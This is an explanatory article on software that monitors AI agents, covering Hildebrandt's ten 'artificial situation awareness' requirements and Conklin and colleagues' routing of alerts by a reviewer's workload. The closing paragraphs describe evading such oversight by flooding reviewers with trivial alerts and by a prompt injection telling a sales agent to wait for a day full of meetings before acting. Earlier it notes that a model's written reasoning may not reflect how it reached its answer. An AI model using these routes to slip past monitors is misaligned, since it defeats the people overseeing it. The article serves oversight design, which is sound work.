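Gao and colleagues favour the distributed theory for AI because an AI system is partly a tool and partly a teammate. In their framework, the person, the AI and the team as a whole all follow the same cycle, in which they explore the world, update their understanding of it and act. The framework is a conceptual proposal, so an engineer would still have to decide what the software should do.

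### Ten requirements for software that watches

Hildebrandt, who works at a Norwegian energy research institute, argues that an AI system needs a functional equivalent of awareness to support an operator's awareness. He calls this "artificial situation awareness" and stresses that the term doesn't imply consciousness. It consists of ten requirements, illustrated here for a program that watches the sales agent.

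| Requirement | What the software must do | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time perception | Take in live data continuously | It reads each tool call as it happens |
| Structured comprehension | Combine the data using knowledge of the field | It links the export to the email before it |
| Projection | Model what may happen, and when | It warns that the file could leave in two seconds |
| Temporal depth | Keep a history, from seconds to weeks | It finds no export in earlier inbox tasks |
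| Transparency | Let people inspect its internal state | It lists the records behind its alert |
| Operator state modelling | Estimate the person's workload, attention and trust | It registers that the analyst has six open cases |
| Auditability | Record how it got from data to conclusion | It keeps the data as they stood at 2 a.m. |
| Governed activation | Follow explicit rules on when to inform, recommend or act | It may pause an export but not lock an account |
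| Inter-agent coherence | Resolve contradictions between its own parts | One part rates the export as routine, another as theft |
| Self-monitoring | Assess how reliable its own work is | It reports that its mail data are ten minutes old |

The first three are Endsley's levels, adapted for software. Several of the others deal with problems that arise because a person has to rely on the result. Self-monitoring is included partly because people often don't realise they have lost awareness, and engineers can at least try to build a program that detects when this happens to it.

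Hildebrandt's example is a simulated air traffic control room. One aircraft turns left to avoid bad weather. Several specialised AI agents process the weather, the pilot's intention and the likely flight paths, and find that the aircraft will come too close to another in four or five minutes. A supervisor agent checks that their conclusions agree. A set of rules then determines how strongly to advise the controller, who sees the conflict, some ways to resolve it and how controllers resolved similar ones before. The software can read from the operational systems but cannot send them commands.

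Hildebrandt rates three designs against the ten requirements. A language model alone meets none of them, though it gets minimal ratings for comprehension and projection. A model that looks up documents before it answers partly meets four. A group of agents with a structured store of facts and rules fully meets all ten.

These ratings are Hildebrandt's judgement of what each design could do in principle, and he describes the requirements as "proposed rather than validated". He has not yet built and tested a prototype with operators. The full marks for self-monitoring are especially generous, since he calls it the hardest requirement. Checking a program's confidence, like scoring SAGAT, requires knowing the right answers, which are hard to get outside a simulator. If all the agents use the same language model, they may make the same mistakes and confirm each other's errors.

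Air traffic control is also a favourable example because its separation rule is numerical. The rule that aircraft must stay five nautical miles apart can go into the store of facts, and the software can calculate whether they will. No such number can determine whether an employee would have wanted the customer list. Software that met all ten requirements could connect the request, the email and the export in a fraction of a second, but it would still have to ask someone whether the employee wanted the list.

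### Sending fewer alerts to busy people

Whether asking a person to review a case works depends on how busy that person is. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites an industry survey in which security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not deal with 67% of them and considered 83% false. If the unhandled alerts were a random sample, they would include about 510 real ones a day. The usual remedy is to send people only the riskiest cases, but this does not account for changes in a reviewer's ability to review them.

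Conklin and colleagues also propose routing reviews according to the reviewer's workload. Their example is a sailor on a submarine who tracks other vessels, helps to operate the weapons systems and monitors a cybersecurity display for almost a thousand devices. Sensors on the sailor's body would be impractical, so the software estimates workload from what the submarine is doing. It rates the workload as high if more than 15 vessels are nearby, a torpedo is in the water or there have been three manoeuvres within an hour, and as low during a training exercise.

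The software separately estimates exposure, which is the chance that an outside connection will bring in a real attack. The two estimates can move in opposite directions.

| Load | Exposure | Example | What the software does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | A routine communications session | Sends the sailor more alerts |
| High | Low | Evading a torpedo with no outside connection | Holds back alerts of little value |
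| High | High | Crossing a crowded strait near the surface while connected | Decides by the alert's importance and whether experts on shore can help |

For each alert, the software can handle it alone and log it, ask the sailor to check the single riskiest step, ask for a full review, or pass it to experts on shore if there is a connection. Conklin and colleagues recognise that a sailor who sees few alerts may come to approve them automatically. They therefore require the software to keep every alert it handled alone for a later audit and to send the sailor some randomly chosen cases to review.

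The paper reports no test of whether its scheme improves oversight. The thresholds are provisional, and the central claim, that the submarine's circumstances predict how well the sailor reviews alerts, is a hypothesis. According to the paper, it would count against this claim if these circumstances predicted no more than the AI's own confidence does. The scheme would then amount to ordinary routing by risk.

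The risk estimate has the same weakness as the agent's entries in the sample display. It relies partly on the AI's confidence and written reasoning, and Conklin and colleagues cite research showing that such reasoning often doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer.

An attacker may be able to manipulate the load estimate. Conklin and colleagues leave out some signals because an attacker could influence them, and they mention alert volume as one that might be open to this. Yet their description of the software lists alert volume among the inputs it uses to estimate the sailor's capacity. An attacker could then set off hundreds of trivial alerts, and the software would show the sailor less. An office version would need even more care if it estimated an employee's load from their calendar, because the sales agent can read that calendar. An attacker could use a prompt injection to instruct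 the agent to wait for a day full of meetings.
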